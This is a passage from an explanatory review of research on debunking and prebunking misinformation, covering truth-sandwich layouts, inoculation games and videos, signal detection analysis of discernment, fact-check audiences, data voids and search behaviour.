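Kotz and colleagues measured belief only right after reading, so they could have missed a benefit to memory. *The truth sandwich format does not enhance the correction of misinformation* (2025) largely rules out such a benefit. In two experiments with 1,046 people, corrections of cancer myths worked equally well in both layouts, immediately and after two weeks.

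One of the myths was that sharks don't get cancer. *Supplementary Materials for Truth Sandwich* gives the wording of both entries. The simpler one starts with the claim, calls it false and says that the writer of a 1992 book promoting it was making money from shark cartilage pills. It then gives evidence that sharks get tumors and that the pills don't help cancer patients. The truth sandwich is the same except that the paragraph about tumors comes first.

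The researchers also analyzed the third of participants most favorable to alternative medicine separately. Two weeks after reading either layout, these people still believed the myths less. But their answers to questions about what they would do or recommend, such as whether a relative with cancer should avoid sugar, no longer differed from their answers about uncorrected myths. This group had only 79 people, so the test could have missed a modest effect.

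Penn Medicine's *What are the best ways to debunk COVID vaccine misinformation?* (2025) describes another experiment, in which Jessica Fishman's team showed messages to American adults concerned about vaccine safety and measured their intentions to vaccinate. According to CIDRAP's *COVID vaccine myth-busting can work, study suggests*, 361 of the 892 participants had already had at least two doses. Among these 361, people who read a myth followed by a fact intended more strongly to get a booster than people who read no message. The truth sandwich and the fact alone made no significant difference. None of the messages changed the intentions of participants who had received one dose or none.

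With only about 90 people in each group, one message can narrowly reach statistical significance and another narrowly miss it even if they work equally well, so the experiment doesn't establish that myth-then-fact messages work better than the others. It is better evidence against the fear that stating the myth first puts people off vaccination.

### A denial and a replacement

What an entry contains matters more than the order. The shortest entry on alcohol and sleep would be a denial:

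> Alcohol promotes sleep: false.

A longer entry could replace the myth with an explanation:

> Alcohol promotes sleep: false. A drink may help people fall asleep, but it disrupts REM sleep, the stage with the most vivid dreams. The sleep that follows is shallow, and people wake several times.

Someone who has fallen asleep quickly after two glasses of wine has some evidence for the myth. The denial contradicts this experience without explaining it, so the reader may decide that the fact-checker is wrong. The longer entry accepts that the wine helped them fall asleep and explains why they still slept badly. Like the arson evidence in the warehouse fire story, this explanation gives the reader something to replace the discredited idea. It may also make the verdict easier to remember, because anyone who recalls that alcohol disrupts sleep can work out that the claim was false.

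Some myths don't explain anything, so an entry has no alternative cause to give. It can instead explain why people repeat the claim, as the entry on sharks did by mentioning the pills.

*Sustaining corrected beliefs in false news headlines over time* reports one of the best tests of adding the true version to a debunked claim. In two experiments, 720 people in total rated false headlines taken from claims on fact-checking websites. They then saw either the headline again, labelled as false, only the true version, or the labelled headline followed by the true version. For example, one false headline named Virginia as the largest recipient of federal money, and the true version named California.

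| Time of the test | Labelled headline compared with the true version alone | Labelled headline plus true version compared with the labelled headline alone |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | Less belief in the false headline (d of at least 0.40) | No clear difference |
| After a week | Less belief (d = 0.18) | Less belief (d = 0.21) |
| After a month | No clear difference (d = 0.04) | Less belief (d of at least 0.21) |

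*Sustaining corrected beliefs in false news headlines over time* suggests that a bare label works well at first but wears off sooner than a replacement does. The study may slightly overstate the replacement's benefit, because people who saw both versions had 16 seconds to read them and the others had only 8. Still, the result agrees with the earlier finding by Swire, Ecker and Lewandowsky that detailed explanations reduced belief in myths for longer than labels did.

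A more detailed explanation doesn't necessarily help. *You're Definitely Wrong, Maybe* (2021) reports a survey experiment with 2,228 participants, in which those willing to share a false story received a correction. Simple and detailed explanations made little difference to their willingness to accept the correction, and neither did direct or hedged wording. The experiment measured reactions to a correction, though, and detail may matter more for what people remember weeks later.

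### Readers who see only the headline

Many people see only the headline of a fact-check, in a search result or a social media feed. The headline of the margarine entry could be "Is margarine one molecule away from plastic?", "Margarine is one molecule away from plastic: false" or "Margarine is a mixture of fats or oils with water".

CrossCheck France, in which more than 40 newsrooms jointly checked rumors during the 2017 presidential election, always wrote its headlines as questions. The aim was to make readers curious and to avoid repeating rumors as statements. In *Combatting rumors around the French election*, Fazio, Hong and Pillai (2023) gave Americans real CrossCheck articles with either the original question or a denial as the headline. One denial was that Emmanuel Macron was not wearing an earpiece during a debate.

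In the first experiment, average belief in the false rumors fell from 4.0 to 2.0 out of ten when the headline was a question and from 4.3 to 1.7 when it was a denial. In the second, average belief a week later was 2.8 with a question and 2.5 with a denial. Neither experiment showed a significant difference between the two headlines, but they could reliably detect only differences of about 1.3 points or more. Kotz and colleagues also compared questions with statements, in a much larger German sample, and found no effect.

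These participants all had the article in front of them, but only about two thirds answered correctly when Fazio and colleagues asked them, right after reading, which verdict it had given. Someone who sees the question and scrolls on never gets the verdict, much like the participants who read unfamiliar claims without one and believed them more a week later. Challenger and colleagues raise the same concern about their question-and-answer posters. Fazio and colleagues note that repeating a claim as a question raises belief less than repeating it as a statement, so the question probably does less harm than the bare claim.

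The experiments with 8-second corrections come closest to comparing the other two headlines. A false headline with a label worked better at first than the true version alone, perhaps because people didn't always realise that the true version contradicted what they had read. When they didn't recognise it as a correction, they believed the false headline more than they had at the start. This is only a correlation, and it may arise because people who still believe a headline assume that nobody corrected it.

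Everyone in those experiments had just read the false headline. A headline about fats and water wouldn't introduce the idea that margarine resembles plastic to someone who had never heard it. But people searching for the claim couldn't tell from that headline that the page answers it. Because a register's readers often arrive by searching, a headline that states the claim and its verdict is the safer choice.

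Full Fact's headline on margarine already denies the claim. The line that states the claim without a denial is riskier, because a search engine or a screenshot could separate it from the verdict below. Putting "false" on the same line would reduce that risk. Full Fact could move the explanation about polymers above the claim, or split it between the lines before and after the claim (a "truth sandwich"), without much effect on readers. Deleting the explanation would probably do more harm, because readers would have only a verdict to remember.

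## Warning people before they meet a false claim

Most of the layout experiments corrected claims that people already knew, but someone may read a register entry before meeting its claim anywhere else. Psychologists use the term "prebunking" for warning people about a false claim or a manipulation technique before they meet it. A warning about one particular claim can protect people for about a month. Training in manipulation techniques helps people recognise them, but researchers disagree about whether it makes people better at telling true news from false or just more suspicious of both.

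### McGuire's vaccine

William McGuire, an American social psychologist, developed inoculation theory in the early 1960s. He studied beliefs that almost everybody held, such as the idea that people should brush their teeth after every meal. Because people had never heard anyone argue against these beliefs, they had no answers ready, and a single essay attacking one could badly weaken their confidence in it.

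McGuire tested two ways of preparing people for such an essay. Some participants first read arguments in favour of the belief. Others read a few arguments against it, each followed by a refutation. After reading the essay, the second group held on to the belief better. McGuire compared the refuted arguments to a vaccine, which trains the body with a weakened virus. In 54 later tests, these "inoculation" messages on average gave more protection than supportive messages or no message. They worked about as well against arguments the messages hadn't mentioned as against those they had.

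A typical inoculation today begins with a warning that someone may try to mislead the reader. It then gives a weakened version of the misleading argument and refutes it. The warning should create what psychologists call threat, the recognition that one's belief is open to attack. *The Role of Humor in Inoculation Theory* suggests that people may need a certain amount of threat to start preparing a defence, but that threat beyond that level doesn't necessarily bring more resistance.

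Full Fact's entry on margarine has most of these parts. It states the claim in a weak form, without a video or a worried friend to make it convincing, and refutes it with the explanation about polymers. A reader who later hears the claim has an answer ready. But McGuire's participants already held the belief he wanted to protect, while someone new to the margarine claim may have no opinion about what margarine is made of.

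### One claim or a whole technique

A register can prebunk only the claims it lists, but many false claims keep returning for years, and officials can predict some rumors before an election. The reader still has to see the right entry before meeting the claim.

Teaching people to recognize manipulation techniques, such as scapegoating or false choices, avoids this problem. It may help with claims that nobody has checked yet, but registers usually don't offer such training. The training wouldn't help much with a claim like "margarine is one molecule away from plastic", which sounds like a calm statement of fact and blames nobody. Outrage is also an unreliable sign that a headline is false, since some true headlines are full of it.

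The first of five experiments in *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) is one of the best tests of prebunking a single claim. Its 1,825 participants estimated what percentage of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming. They also read a misleading petition suggesting that scientists disagree. The petition lowered the average estimate from 84% to 80% among people who had not been prebunked. Among those who had just read a text refuting the petition's message, the estimate rose from 85% to 92%. Resisting the petition would only have kept their estimate at 85%, so the text must also have taught them something about the consensus.

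Other participants read the petition about 8 or 29 days after the inoculation, much as someone might read a register entry and see the claim weeks later. The inoculated group still gave higher estimates than the control group. Earlier research reviewed in *Processing of misinformation as motivational and cognitive biases* found that inoculation against the same climate claim worked for both Democrats and Republicans.

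### Games and videos

The best-known training in misinformation techniques is *Bad News*, a free online game that takes about 15 minutes. Players pose as fake-news creators and try to gain followers without losing all their credibility. They practise six techniques, including impersonating people, stirring up emotion and inventing conspiracy theories. A similar game about COVID-19, *Go Viral!*, takes about five minutes.

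In the first large test of *Bad News*, about 14,000 volunteers rated the reliability of three false and two true news items before and after playing. Ratings of the false items fell by at least 0.30 standard deviations, while ratings of the true items hardly changed. A second experiment added a control group that played Tetris. Graham, Skov and colleagues (2023) recount in *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* that its 196 participants rated 18 false tweets and only 3 true ones, and that *Bad News* lowered belief in the false tweets by 0.60 standard deviations more than Tetris did.

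Videos can reach many more people than games can. *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues, 2022) reports six experiments on five videos of about 90 seconds, each about one manipulation technique. In these experiments, 6,464 Americans watched one of the videos or a video about freezer burn. They then rated ten invented social media posts. About half of the posts used the technique, and the rest were neutral posts similar in subject and length.

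The videos improved people's ability to tell which posts used the technique by 0.28 to 0.68 standard deviations. They had less effect on judgments of which posts were trustworthy (0.10 to 0.44) and on decisions about which to share (0.10 to 0.34). The posts that used a technique weren't necessarily false, so these figures don't directly measure whether people got better at spotting falsehoods.

Roozenbeek and colleagues also ran two of the videos as advertisements on YouTube, where about 967,000 people watched at least 30 seconds. Within a day, some viewers answered one question about which technique a headline used. One headline presented a false choice between caffeine keeping people awake for four hours and caffeine doing nothing. Among 22,632 answers, viewers did better than similar users who hadn't seen a video. The effect size (Cohen's h) was 0.09, just short of the 0.10 the researchers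 had set beforehand as the smallest effect of interest.

An effect size of h = 0.09 means the share of correct answers rose by at most 4.5 percentage points. At about five cents a view, each additional correct answer cost at least $1.10. Every headline in the field test used a manipulation technique, so people who had started to see manipulation everywhere could also have scored better.

The largest campaign so far reached more than 120 million YouTube users before the European elections of 2024. *Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations* (Biddlestone, Goldberg and colleagues, 2026) later tested the campaign's videos on 19,735 people aged 45 and over. The 50-second versions warned about scapegoating, taking information out of context and discrediting opponents with personal attacks. They improved people's ability to distinguish manipulative from neutral posts,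 but the effects were small, ranging from about 0.08 to 0.38 across all measures. The 20-second versions were less consistent, and those on scapegoating and missing context made no significant difference when participants rated how manipulative posts were.

People find it harder to spot a manipulation technique when nobody asks them about it. *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed* (Wang, Phillips and colleagues, 2025) tested whether training about emotional language helps people when they use a feed, and found that its effect was limited. The American Psychological Association's *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* cites a more favourable experiment, in which inoculated people liked and shared less misinformation in a simulated feed.

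### How quickly protection fades

Maertens and colleagues compared a text, a game and a video over a month. Some participants received a booster after eight or nine days, which repeated the lesson or part of it. The table gives the size of the benefit compared with a control group:

| Type of inoculation | Immediately | After 8 or 9 days | After 29 days | After 29 days, with a booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
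| Text about one climate claim | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| *Bad News* | 0.78 | 0.24 (not significant) | Not significant | Not significant |
| Video about emotional language | 0.30 | – | 0.23 | 0.44 (best of three boosters) |

The rows show different measures, so the fall within each row is more informative than the differences between rows. The text lost about half its effect in the first eight days and only a little more in the next three weeks. Maertens and colleagues write in their abstract that protection from videos can last a month, but in their discussion they write that it lost significance within two weeks. The experiment in the table, which had 2,220 participants, supports the longer estimate.

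They also tested why the protection fades. Participants who remembered more of the lesson in multiple-choice tests resisted misinformation better, and boosters improved their memory but didn't make them feel more motivated to resist. One booster video only reminded people that misinformation was a threat. A month after the original lesson, the effect was hardly larger among people who had seen it (0.26) than among people who had received no booster (0.23). The video that reviewed the signs of emotional manipulation raised the effect to 0.44, although the margins of error for these figures overlap.

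Like prebunking, ordinary corrections fade mainly because people forget them. Readers who return to a register entry would probably benefit most from rereading the explanation. A banner warning that misinformation is everywhere would resemble the booster that had almost no effect.

### Better judgment or more suspicion

Someone who distrusts all news will reject every false story, but also every true one. Researchers use signal detection theory to tell whether people have become better at judging news or just more suspicious of it. The theory grew out of work on radar operators in the Second World War. An operator who reports every blip as an aircraft never misses one but raises many false alarms.

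Let H be the share of false items that a person calls false, and FA the share of true items that the person wrongly calls false. Two formulas then describe the person's answers:

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)]

The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.7) is about 0.52 and z(0.3) is about −0.52. The first measure, d′ ("d-prime"), is discrimination, which is how well the person separates false items from true ones. The second, c, is response bias, which is 0 when the person makes both kinds of error equally often and negative when the person is too ready to call items false.

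Suppose that a group plays a game and then catches more of the false headlines:

| | Before the game | After the game |
|---|---|---|
| False headlines called false (H) | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| True headlines called false (FA) | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| Discrimination (d′) | 1.05 | 1.04 |
| Response bias (c) | 0 | −0.32 |

The players have become more suspicious of headlines but no better at telling true ones from false ones. A researcher who looked only at false headlines would still report an improvement of ten percentage points. The added suspicion would do a lot of harm in ordinary life, where most news is true. If 50 of 1,000 headlines are false, the players now catch 5 more false ones and reject 114 more true ones.

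Subtracting FA (the share of true items called false) from H (the share of false items called false) can show an improvement when people have only become more suspicious. A trusting group might call 20% of false items and 3% of true items false, a gap of 17 percentage points. If the group became more suspicious and those figures rose to 70% and 30%, the gap would grow to 40 points, even though d′, which measures the ability to tell true items from false ones, stayed at about 1.05.

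People may already be too suspicious on average. *Belief in & interventions against misinformation* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) presents data from 67 papers with 194,438 participants. In 298 of 303 comparisons, people rated true news as more accurate than false news, but in 203 they made slightly more errors by doubting true news than by believing false news.

### The dispute over *Bad News*

*Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) reanalysed data from five papers on the games *Bad News* and *Go Viral!*. Some of the original researchers had collected ratings of true items but left them out of the main analysis or didn't report them.

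Participants had answered on seven-point scales, which allow a finer measure than d′. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham used the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a person rates a randomly chosen true item above a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect discrimination. Their measure of bias runs from −1 to 1 and, unlike c, rises when people call more items false.

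| Group | AUC before | AUC after | Bias before | Bias after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Bad News*, first large test (13,564 people) | 0.88 | 0.91 | −0.09 | 0.04 |
| *Bad News*, experiment with Tetris (96 people) | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| Tetris, same experiment (102 people) | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| *Go Viral!* (151 people) | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| Control group for *Go Viral!* (235 people) | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.08 | 0.11 |

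In the Tetris experiment, *Bad News* players became more suspicious but did not get significantly better at telling true from false. *Go Viral!* players did get better at it, but the control group improved nearly as much. The best evidence for the games is the first large test, whose participants got slightly better at telling true from false. However, they judged only five items, and the researchers had written the false ones themselves. Participants' suspicion also changed more than twice as much as that ability did (0.40 against 0.17 standard deviations).

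Graham and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with new data. Four teams of psychology students at the University of Victoria in Canada each repeated the Tetris experiment with 24 false and 8 true tweets, testing 353 participants in total. *Bad News* players lowered their ratings of false tweets by 0.58 standard deviations and of true tweets by 0.51. The game reduced belief in false tweets significantly more than belief in true ones in only one team's experiment.

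The American Psychological Association's statement suggests that such suspicion may come partly from study design, for example when participants see more false items than true ones. People who notice that most of the tweets are false have good reason to become stricter. But the Tetris players in these replications saw the same mixture and became only slightly stricter, so the mixture alone can't explain the effect of the other game.

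Researchers who develop inoculation have replied with changes to the games and with more data. *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions* (Leder, Schellinger and colleagues, 2024) reports that the games improved players' discernment more when they included exercises that told players whether their judgments were right.

*A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) covers 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. It finds that both games and videos helped people tell misinformation from reliable information without making them more suspicious overall. The European video tests are consistent with this, since none of the videos significantly changed how manipulative people found the neutral posts.

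*The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, a meta-analysis of 30 experiments with 30,530 participants, finds that inoculation and media literacy training made people more willing to call information false but no better at telling true from false. Paying people for correct answers did improve their ability to tell the two apart, which suggests that some mistakes come from lack of effort.

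An older, widely cited meta-analysis doesn't settle the question. *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*, by Chang Lu and colleagues (2023), found a benefit of 0.20 for discernment. In August 2025, *Concerns Regarding the Methodology of a Psychological Inoculation Meta-Analysis on Misinformation*, by Loughnan, van Stekelenburg and colleagues, raised "serious concerns" about it. That same month, *Correction*, by Lu, Hu and colleagues, changed the meta-analysis's stated criteria to allow studies without random assignment.

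In *Helping people spot misinformation*, the psychologist Tom Stafford points out that the 33 favourable experiments all come from the same extended research group and may share a flaw, such as false items with unrealistically obvious signs of manipulation. If they do, more experiments of the same kind wouldn't make the conclusion more reliable. Stafford still finds the new analysis persuasive enough to think somewhat better of inoculation than before. He also mentions an independent study by Hoes and colleagues (2024), in which people became more sceptical but no better at telling true from false.

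The choice of test items could explain much of the disagreement. In the video experiments, the two kinds of post differed in whether they used a technique such as a false choice or scapegoating, so people who learned to spot the technique were bound to do better. Outside the laboratory, these techniques are a less reliable guide to whether a claim is true. The evidence that technique training improves judgment of everyday news is therefore weaker than the evidence that it teaches people to recognise techniques.

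A verdict on a particular claim gives readers less reason to distrust everything else, because it identifies which claim is false and explains why. But registers can still make readers distrust true claims. In the experiments on layout, people who read only corrected myths about a topic later gave lower ratings to true statements about it. Registers could reduce this risk by including more claims that turned out to be true.

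### Before, during or after the headline

*Timing matters when correcting fake news* (Brashier, Pennycook and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments, with 2,683 participants in total, that varied only the timing of fact-checks. Participants rated the accuracy of 18 true and 18 false headlines. One group saw the label "true" or "false" just before each headline, another saw it with the headline, and a third saw it just after rating the headline. A control group saw no labels. A week later, everyone rated the same headlines again without labels.

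| When the label appeared | Change in wrong answers a week later, compared with no label |
|---|---|
| Before the headline | 6.6% more in the first experiment, 5.7% fewer in the second |
| With the headline | 8.6% fewer |
| After the headline | 25.3% fewer |

Labels shown afterwards probably worked best because they acted as feedback. A participant who had just rated a headline as accurate and then saw "false" was surprised, and people tend to remember surprising corrections. Someone who saw "false" first may not have read the headline carefully enough to connect it with the label. But much of the advantage came from true headlines. For belief in false headlines alone, the difference between showing labels with the headline and showing them after it was not statistically significant.

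Brashier and colleagues also say the result supports the view that corrected claims keep their influence because people forget the correction. If people instead refused to change their minds, a label shown before the claim should have worked best, because they would have had no belief to change.

A label shown before a headline isn't much like a register entry, so this result doesn't show that reading a register in advance is useless. The label was a single word about a claim the participant hadn't yet seen, with no argument to remember. An entry gives the claim and the verdict together, so reading one before meeting the claim elsewhere is more like seeing the label with the headline. The group that did that made 8.6% fewer errors a week later, and an entry with an explanation should do better, as the text about the climate petition did.

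The comparison still favours looking a claim up after meeting it. A reader who does this has usually formed an impression of the claim already, so the verdict works as feedback. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham note that Grady and colleagues (2021) found prebunking more effective than debunking, so it isn't settled which order works better. If feedback is what helps, a register could ask visitors to guess whether a claim is true before showing them the verdict, though anyone who left after guessing would have read the claim without its correction.

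## Who finds a register, and when it spreads a claim to new people

A register entry can correct only the people who read it, and most people who meet a false claim never read the fact-check of it. Some of the entry's readers had never heard the claim before. Whether the entry does more good than harm depends on how many readers of each kind it has, and on what they would have found without it.

### The break-even audience

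Suppose that B readers already believe a claim and lose b points of belief each, while U readers are new to it and gain u points each. The entry does net harm when:

U × u > B × b

In other words, it does net harm when U / B, the number of newcomers per believer, is greater than b / u. On a scale from 0 to 100, the illustrative figures used earlier are b = 30 and u = 2. Other assumptions lower the threshold of 15 newcomers per believer:

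| Illustrative case | b | u | Newcomers per believer at break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone reads the whole entry | 30 | 2 | 15 |
| Half of the believers' correction has worn off | 15 | 2 | 7.5 |
| Newcomers see the claim without the verdict | 30 | 5 | 6 |

The 2-point rise is a rough upper limit from the experiments on people new to a claim. If the true rise is zero, no number of newcomers makes the entry harmful. The 5-point rise corresponds to the rise among people in those experiments who read a claim with no verdict.

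Adding up points this way treats 15 people who each move from 40 to 42 the same as one person who moves from 80 to 50. The 15 may never act on such a small change, while the one person might get vaccinated. For decisions like vaccination, the formula probably exaggerates the harm.

It also assumes that the newcomers would otherwise never have heard the claim. Let p be the share who would have met it anyway, and v the number of points by which having read the entry lowers their belief when they do. Newcomers as a group then end up believing the claim more only if:

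(1 − p) × u > p × v

If u is 2 and v is 10, which are again invented numbers, this happens only when p is below one sixth. An entry would therefore protect newcomers on average if half the country is about to hear the rumor, but it might not if the rumor is from a small forum.

### Who reads fact-checks

In *Exposure to untrustworthy websites in the 2016 U.S. election*, Guess, Nyhan and Reifler combined a survey with the browsing records of 2,525 Americans from 7 October to 14 November 2016. They estimate that 44% of American adults visited an untrustworthy website in those weeks and that 25% visited a fact-check on PolitiFact, FactCheck.org, Snopes or the *Washington Post*'s Fact Checker. But of 111 people who had read an article that fact-checkers had debunked, only three (2.7%) also read the debunking. That figure is rough because the sample is small, but the true share is unlikely to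 be above about 8%.

About 74% of people who read fact-checks had also visited an untrustworthy site, compared with 34% of everyone else, probably because people who follow politics closely come across both. Few visitors to untrustworthy sites looked for a second opinion. They went to Google within 30 seconds after only 2% of visits, half the rate after visits to ordinary news sites.

The 2.7% is the share of exposed people whom the right fact-check reached. The break-even calculation requires the share of a fact-check's readers who already believed the claim. Browsing records can't show this, because someone may have heard the claim from a relative or seen it on Facebook without clicking.

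More recent records show an even smaller audience for fact-checks about election fraud. In *Inattention and Differential Exposure*, Lavigne, Fogarty and colleagues studied what Americans read online about the subject around the 2020 and 2022 elections. In the 2020 data, 9% of Joe Biden's supporters and 4% of Donald Trump's visited at least one of these fact-checks. In 2022, the figures were 1.7% and 0.9%. Just 1% of participants accounted for 64% of all views of these fact-checks in 2020.

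The fact-checks did work on people who read them. In a January 2021 experiment, Lavigne and colleagues gave some participants a shortened Associated Press fact-check of Trump's fraud claims. It lowered belief in false statements about the election by 0.20 points on a four-point scale and improved discernment among both Trump's admirers and his critics. If a fact-check had the same effect on the 4% of Trump supporters who found one by themselves, average belief among all Trump supporters would have fallen by only 0.008 points.

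Ordinary news reached many more people. In 2020, 54% of Biden supporters and 42% of Trump supporters opened at least one article that questioned the fraud claims. A register may therefore do more good through journalists who consult it than through its own visitors. But Trump supporters who had seen a sceptical article also saw, within the following week, one that did not question the claims 34% of the time, compared with 17% for Biden supporters.

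### Retracted papers

Scientists have their own registers of discredited claims but often fail to use them. When a journal retracts a paper because of fraud or serious error, it normally publishes a notice, and PubMed, a public index of medical research, marks the paper as retracted. Since 2018, the website Retraction Watch has also run a searchable public database, which now lists more than 50,000 retractions.

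Researchers go on citing papers after they are retracted. Hsiao and Schneider (2021), in *Continued use of retracted papers*, examined citations of 7,813 retracted papers in PubMed. Of the 13,252 passages that cited one of these papers after its retraction, only 722 (5.4%) acknowledged the retraction. The researchers citing them had a professional reason to get their references right and could have found the retractions with a single search.

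Some of them had probably finished writing before the retraction appeared. Others may have worked from a saved copy or taken the reference from another paper's list, and so never seen the notice. The study ends in 2020, soon after the Retraction Watch database opened, so it's a better test of notices and PubMed's labels than of that database. It also can't show how many citations the labels prevented. Still, it suggests that people rarely look up a claim they have no reason to doubt, even when checking is part of their job.

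### The case for silence

Some misinformation specialists argue that journalists should not cover obscure falsehoods. For *The Oxygen of Amplification*, Phillips (2018) interviewed 50 people with close knowledge of the news media about coverage of trolls, conspiracy theorists and white nationalists around the 2016 American election. Many had come to think that even critical articles made these groups more visible and gave them legitimacy. Publicity could also encourage imitators and lead to more harassment.

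Hoaxers may welcome a debunking. Claire Wardle, co-founder of First Draft, which trained journalists to deal with misinformation, said that hoaxers count a debunking by an influential outlet as a win because "it all amounts to coverage". Kwan (2019) quotes her in First Draft's guide for newsrooms, *Responsible Reporting in an Age of Information Disorder*, and advises newsrooms to wait for a "tipping point", after which addressing a falsehood does more good than harm. A claim usually reaches that point when it leaves the small community where it began and crosses to another platform, or when it starts spreading very fast on one platform. Kwan adds that waiting too long is also harmful, because the claim may be out of control by then.

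The tipping point corresponds to p in the calculation above. Once a claim has spread beyond its original community, many of the people who first read about it in a fact-check would soon have heard it anyway. It is difficult to measure how far a claim has spread, because a few organised accounts can push a phrase that hardly anyone was discussing into a list of trending topics.

First Draft changed its work for this reason. During the 2017 French election, its CrossCheck project published debunkings for the public. Afterwards, according to First Draft's *10 questions to ask before covering misinformation*, it mainly emailed its findings to newsrooms and concentrated on stories that software predicted people would share widely. Journalists could then prepare a correction and hold it until the rumor spread.

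Phillips doesn't recommend silence in every case. Her report also lists dangers of saying nothing. Two of these are that a less careful reporter will cover the story instead and that the problem won't go away. One of her interviewees proposed asking whether a falsehood has passed the tipping point, whether debunking it would teach the public something useful, whether people can do anything about it, and whether dislodging it in some places is worth the risk of entrenching it in others. If every answer is no, the story can wait. The interviews are good evidence of what journalists feared and noticed, but they don't measure how coverage changed anyone's beliefs.

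### Data voids

The main objection to silence is that people who have already heard the claim and search for it will find only its promoters if nobody reliable has written about it. Michael Golebiewski of Microsoft called such gaps "data voids" in 2018. The term covers searches that turn up few or no results, usually because the phrase is obscure and people rarely search for it.

*Data Voids*, by Golebiewski and boyd, explains how manipulators use these gaps. They may coin a phrase, fill the web with pages that use it, and then try to get it into the news so that readers search for it. They can also take over an outdated term that reliable writers have abandoned, or publish false accounts of a breaking story before reporters have caught up. Golebiewski and boyd recommend that search engines and writers identify the risky gaps and fill them with good material. Their account partly supports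 the advocates of silence, because a reporter who repeats an unfamiliar phrase can lead readers to search for it and find the manipulators' pages. It would be safer to publish an answer before drawing attention to the phrase.

*Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) provides the best evidence on how searching online affects what people believe. In five experiments, Americans judged whether popular articles, most of them only two or three days old, were true. Professional fact-checkers judged the same articles to provide the correct answers. In the first and last experiments, some participants searched online before answering and others didn't. In the other three, each person rated an article, searched, and rated it again.

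| Experiment | Rise in false articles rated true | Rise in true articles rated true |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Separate groups, within 48 hours of publication | 5.7 points | 7.2 points |
| 2. Same people before and after, within 48 hours | 7.1 points | 2.1 points (not significant) |
| 3. As in 2, but three to six months after publication | 6.6 points | 4.7 points |
| 4. COVID-19 articles, same people before and after | 6.7 points | 3.0 points (not significant) |
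| 5. Separate groups, Google search required | 10.7 points | 15 points |

The figures are percentage points. Searching made people more likely to believe false articles in every experiment, and often true ones too, but it didn't consistently help them tell the two apart. In the second experiment, 17.6% of those who had correctly called an article false or misleading changed their answer to "true" after searching, while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly called it true changed their answer to "false or misleading". Repetition can increase belief, so reading the same article twice might account for some of the rise in the second, third and fourth experiments, but it can't explain the rise in the first and fifth.

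In the fifth experiment, a browser extension recorded what participants searched for and what Google returned. At least one unreliable news site appeared in the results for 38% of people who looked up a false article and 15% of people who looked up a true one. When people pasted in a false article's headline or web address, 77% of searches returned an unreliable site, compared with 21% when they used other wording.

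One article warned of an "engineered famine" caused by lockdowns and vaccine mandates. Of the searches that included the phrase "engineered famine", 63% returned unreliable sites, while searches that included "famine" without "engineered" returned none. Reliable outlets were unlikely to use the full phrase, so the results for it came largely from the people who had invented the idea.

A strong argument for quoting false claims in a register is that people who search for a claim can then find the correction. An accurate page about food supplies that never mentions an "engineered famine" might not appear when somebody searches for those words. Following the old advice to avoid repeating a myth would have kept the correction from the people most likely to need it.

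However, participants whose search results came only from highly reliable sources believed the false articles about as much as people who hadn't searched. Reliable sites may have covered the general subject without addressing the claim. Participants also chose their own search terms, so those who got reliable results may have differed from the others in other ways. Aslett and colleagues note that fact-checkers never examine most false stories and can take days or weeks to publish on the rest. But the problem persisted in the third experiment, after several months had passed.

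Searching can work better than this. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 participants watched misleading videos and then searched the internet to verify them. Their average credibility rating for the videos fell from 2.2 to 1.9. They had found the videos rather unconvincing before searching, and many reliable organisations had written about COVID-19, so these videos were probably easier to check than a new story with its own vocabulary would be.

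Severe data voids seem to be uncommon, but they are much more common than Google's warnings about them. In Data & Society's *Making Sense of Data Voids* (2024), boyd recalls that search engines never used to tell users when there wasn't enough information. Google later introduced banners that do, including one warning that results might not be reliable. For *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search* (2025), Robertson, Williams and colleagues ran 1.4 million queries that people had shared on social media. The reliability warning appeared for 301 of them in October 2023 and for none in September 2024, although the average quality of the results had hardly changed.

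Robertson and colleagues then trained a model to recognise similar results pages that had no banner. It classified between 0.44% and 1.16% of the pages as low-quality data voids, or roughly 6,000 to 16,000 of the queries. The model learned from Google's banners, so it could have picked up their mistakes, but a simple cut-off based on website quality gave a similar range.

The number of people searching for a claim is probably a better guide for a register than the number sharing it. Someone who searches for a claim's exact words has already come across it, so an entry in the search results introduces few new people to the claim and may be the only correction on the page. People new to the claim are more likely to find the entry through a homepage, a newsletter or a social media post. A register can therefore publish an entry on an obscure claim without promoting it, so that the entry is ready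 if the claim later passes the tipping point.

### ClaimReview and Google's search results

From 2015, fact-checkers could make their entries stand out in search results with ClaimReview, markup that labels an entry's claim and verdict for software. Google used the labels to show the claim, the verdict and the name of the fact-checking organisation under the link, so people could learn the verdict without opening the page.

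Google reported that these summaries appeared 120 million times in the European Union in the first half of 2024, or about once for every four residents, according to an Indicator article reposted in beSpacific's *Google Ends Support For ClaimReview*. In 2019, Google had reported more than 11 million views a day, or about 4 billion a year, across its search results worldwide and Google News in five countries. A view means only that a summary appeared on somebody's screen, so these numbers are weak evidence of how many people read the summaries and no evidence of how many believed the claims.

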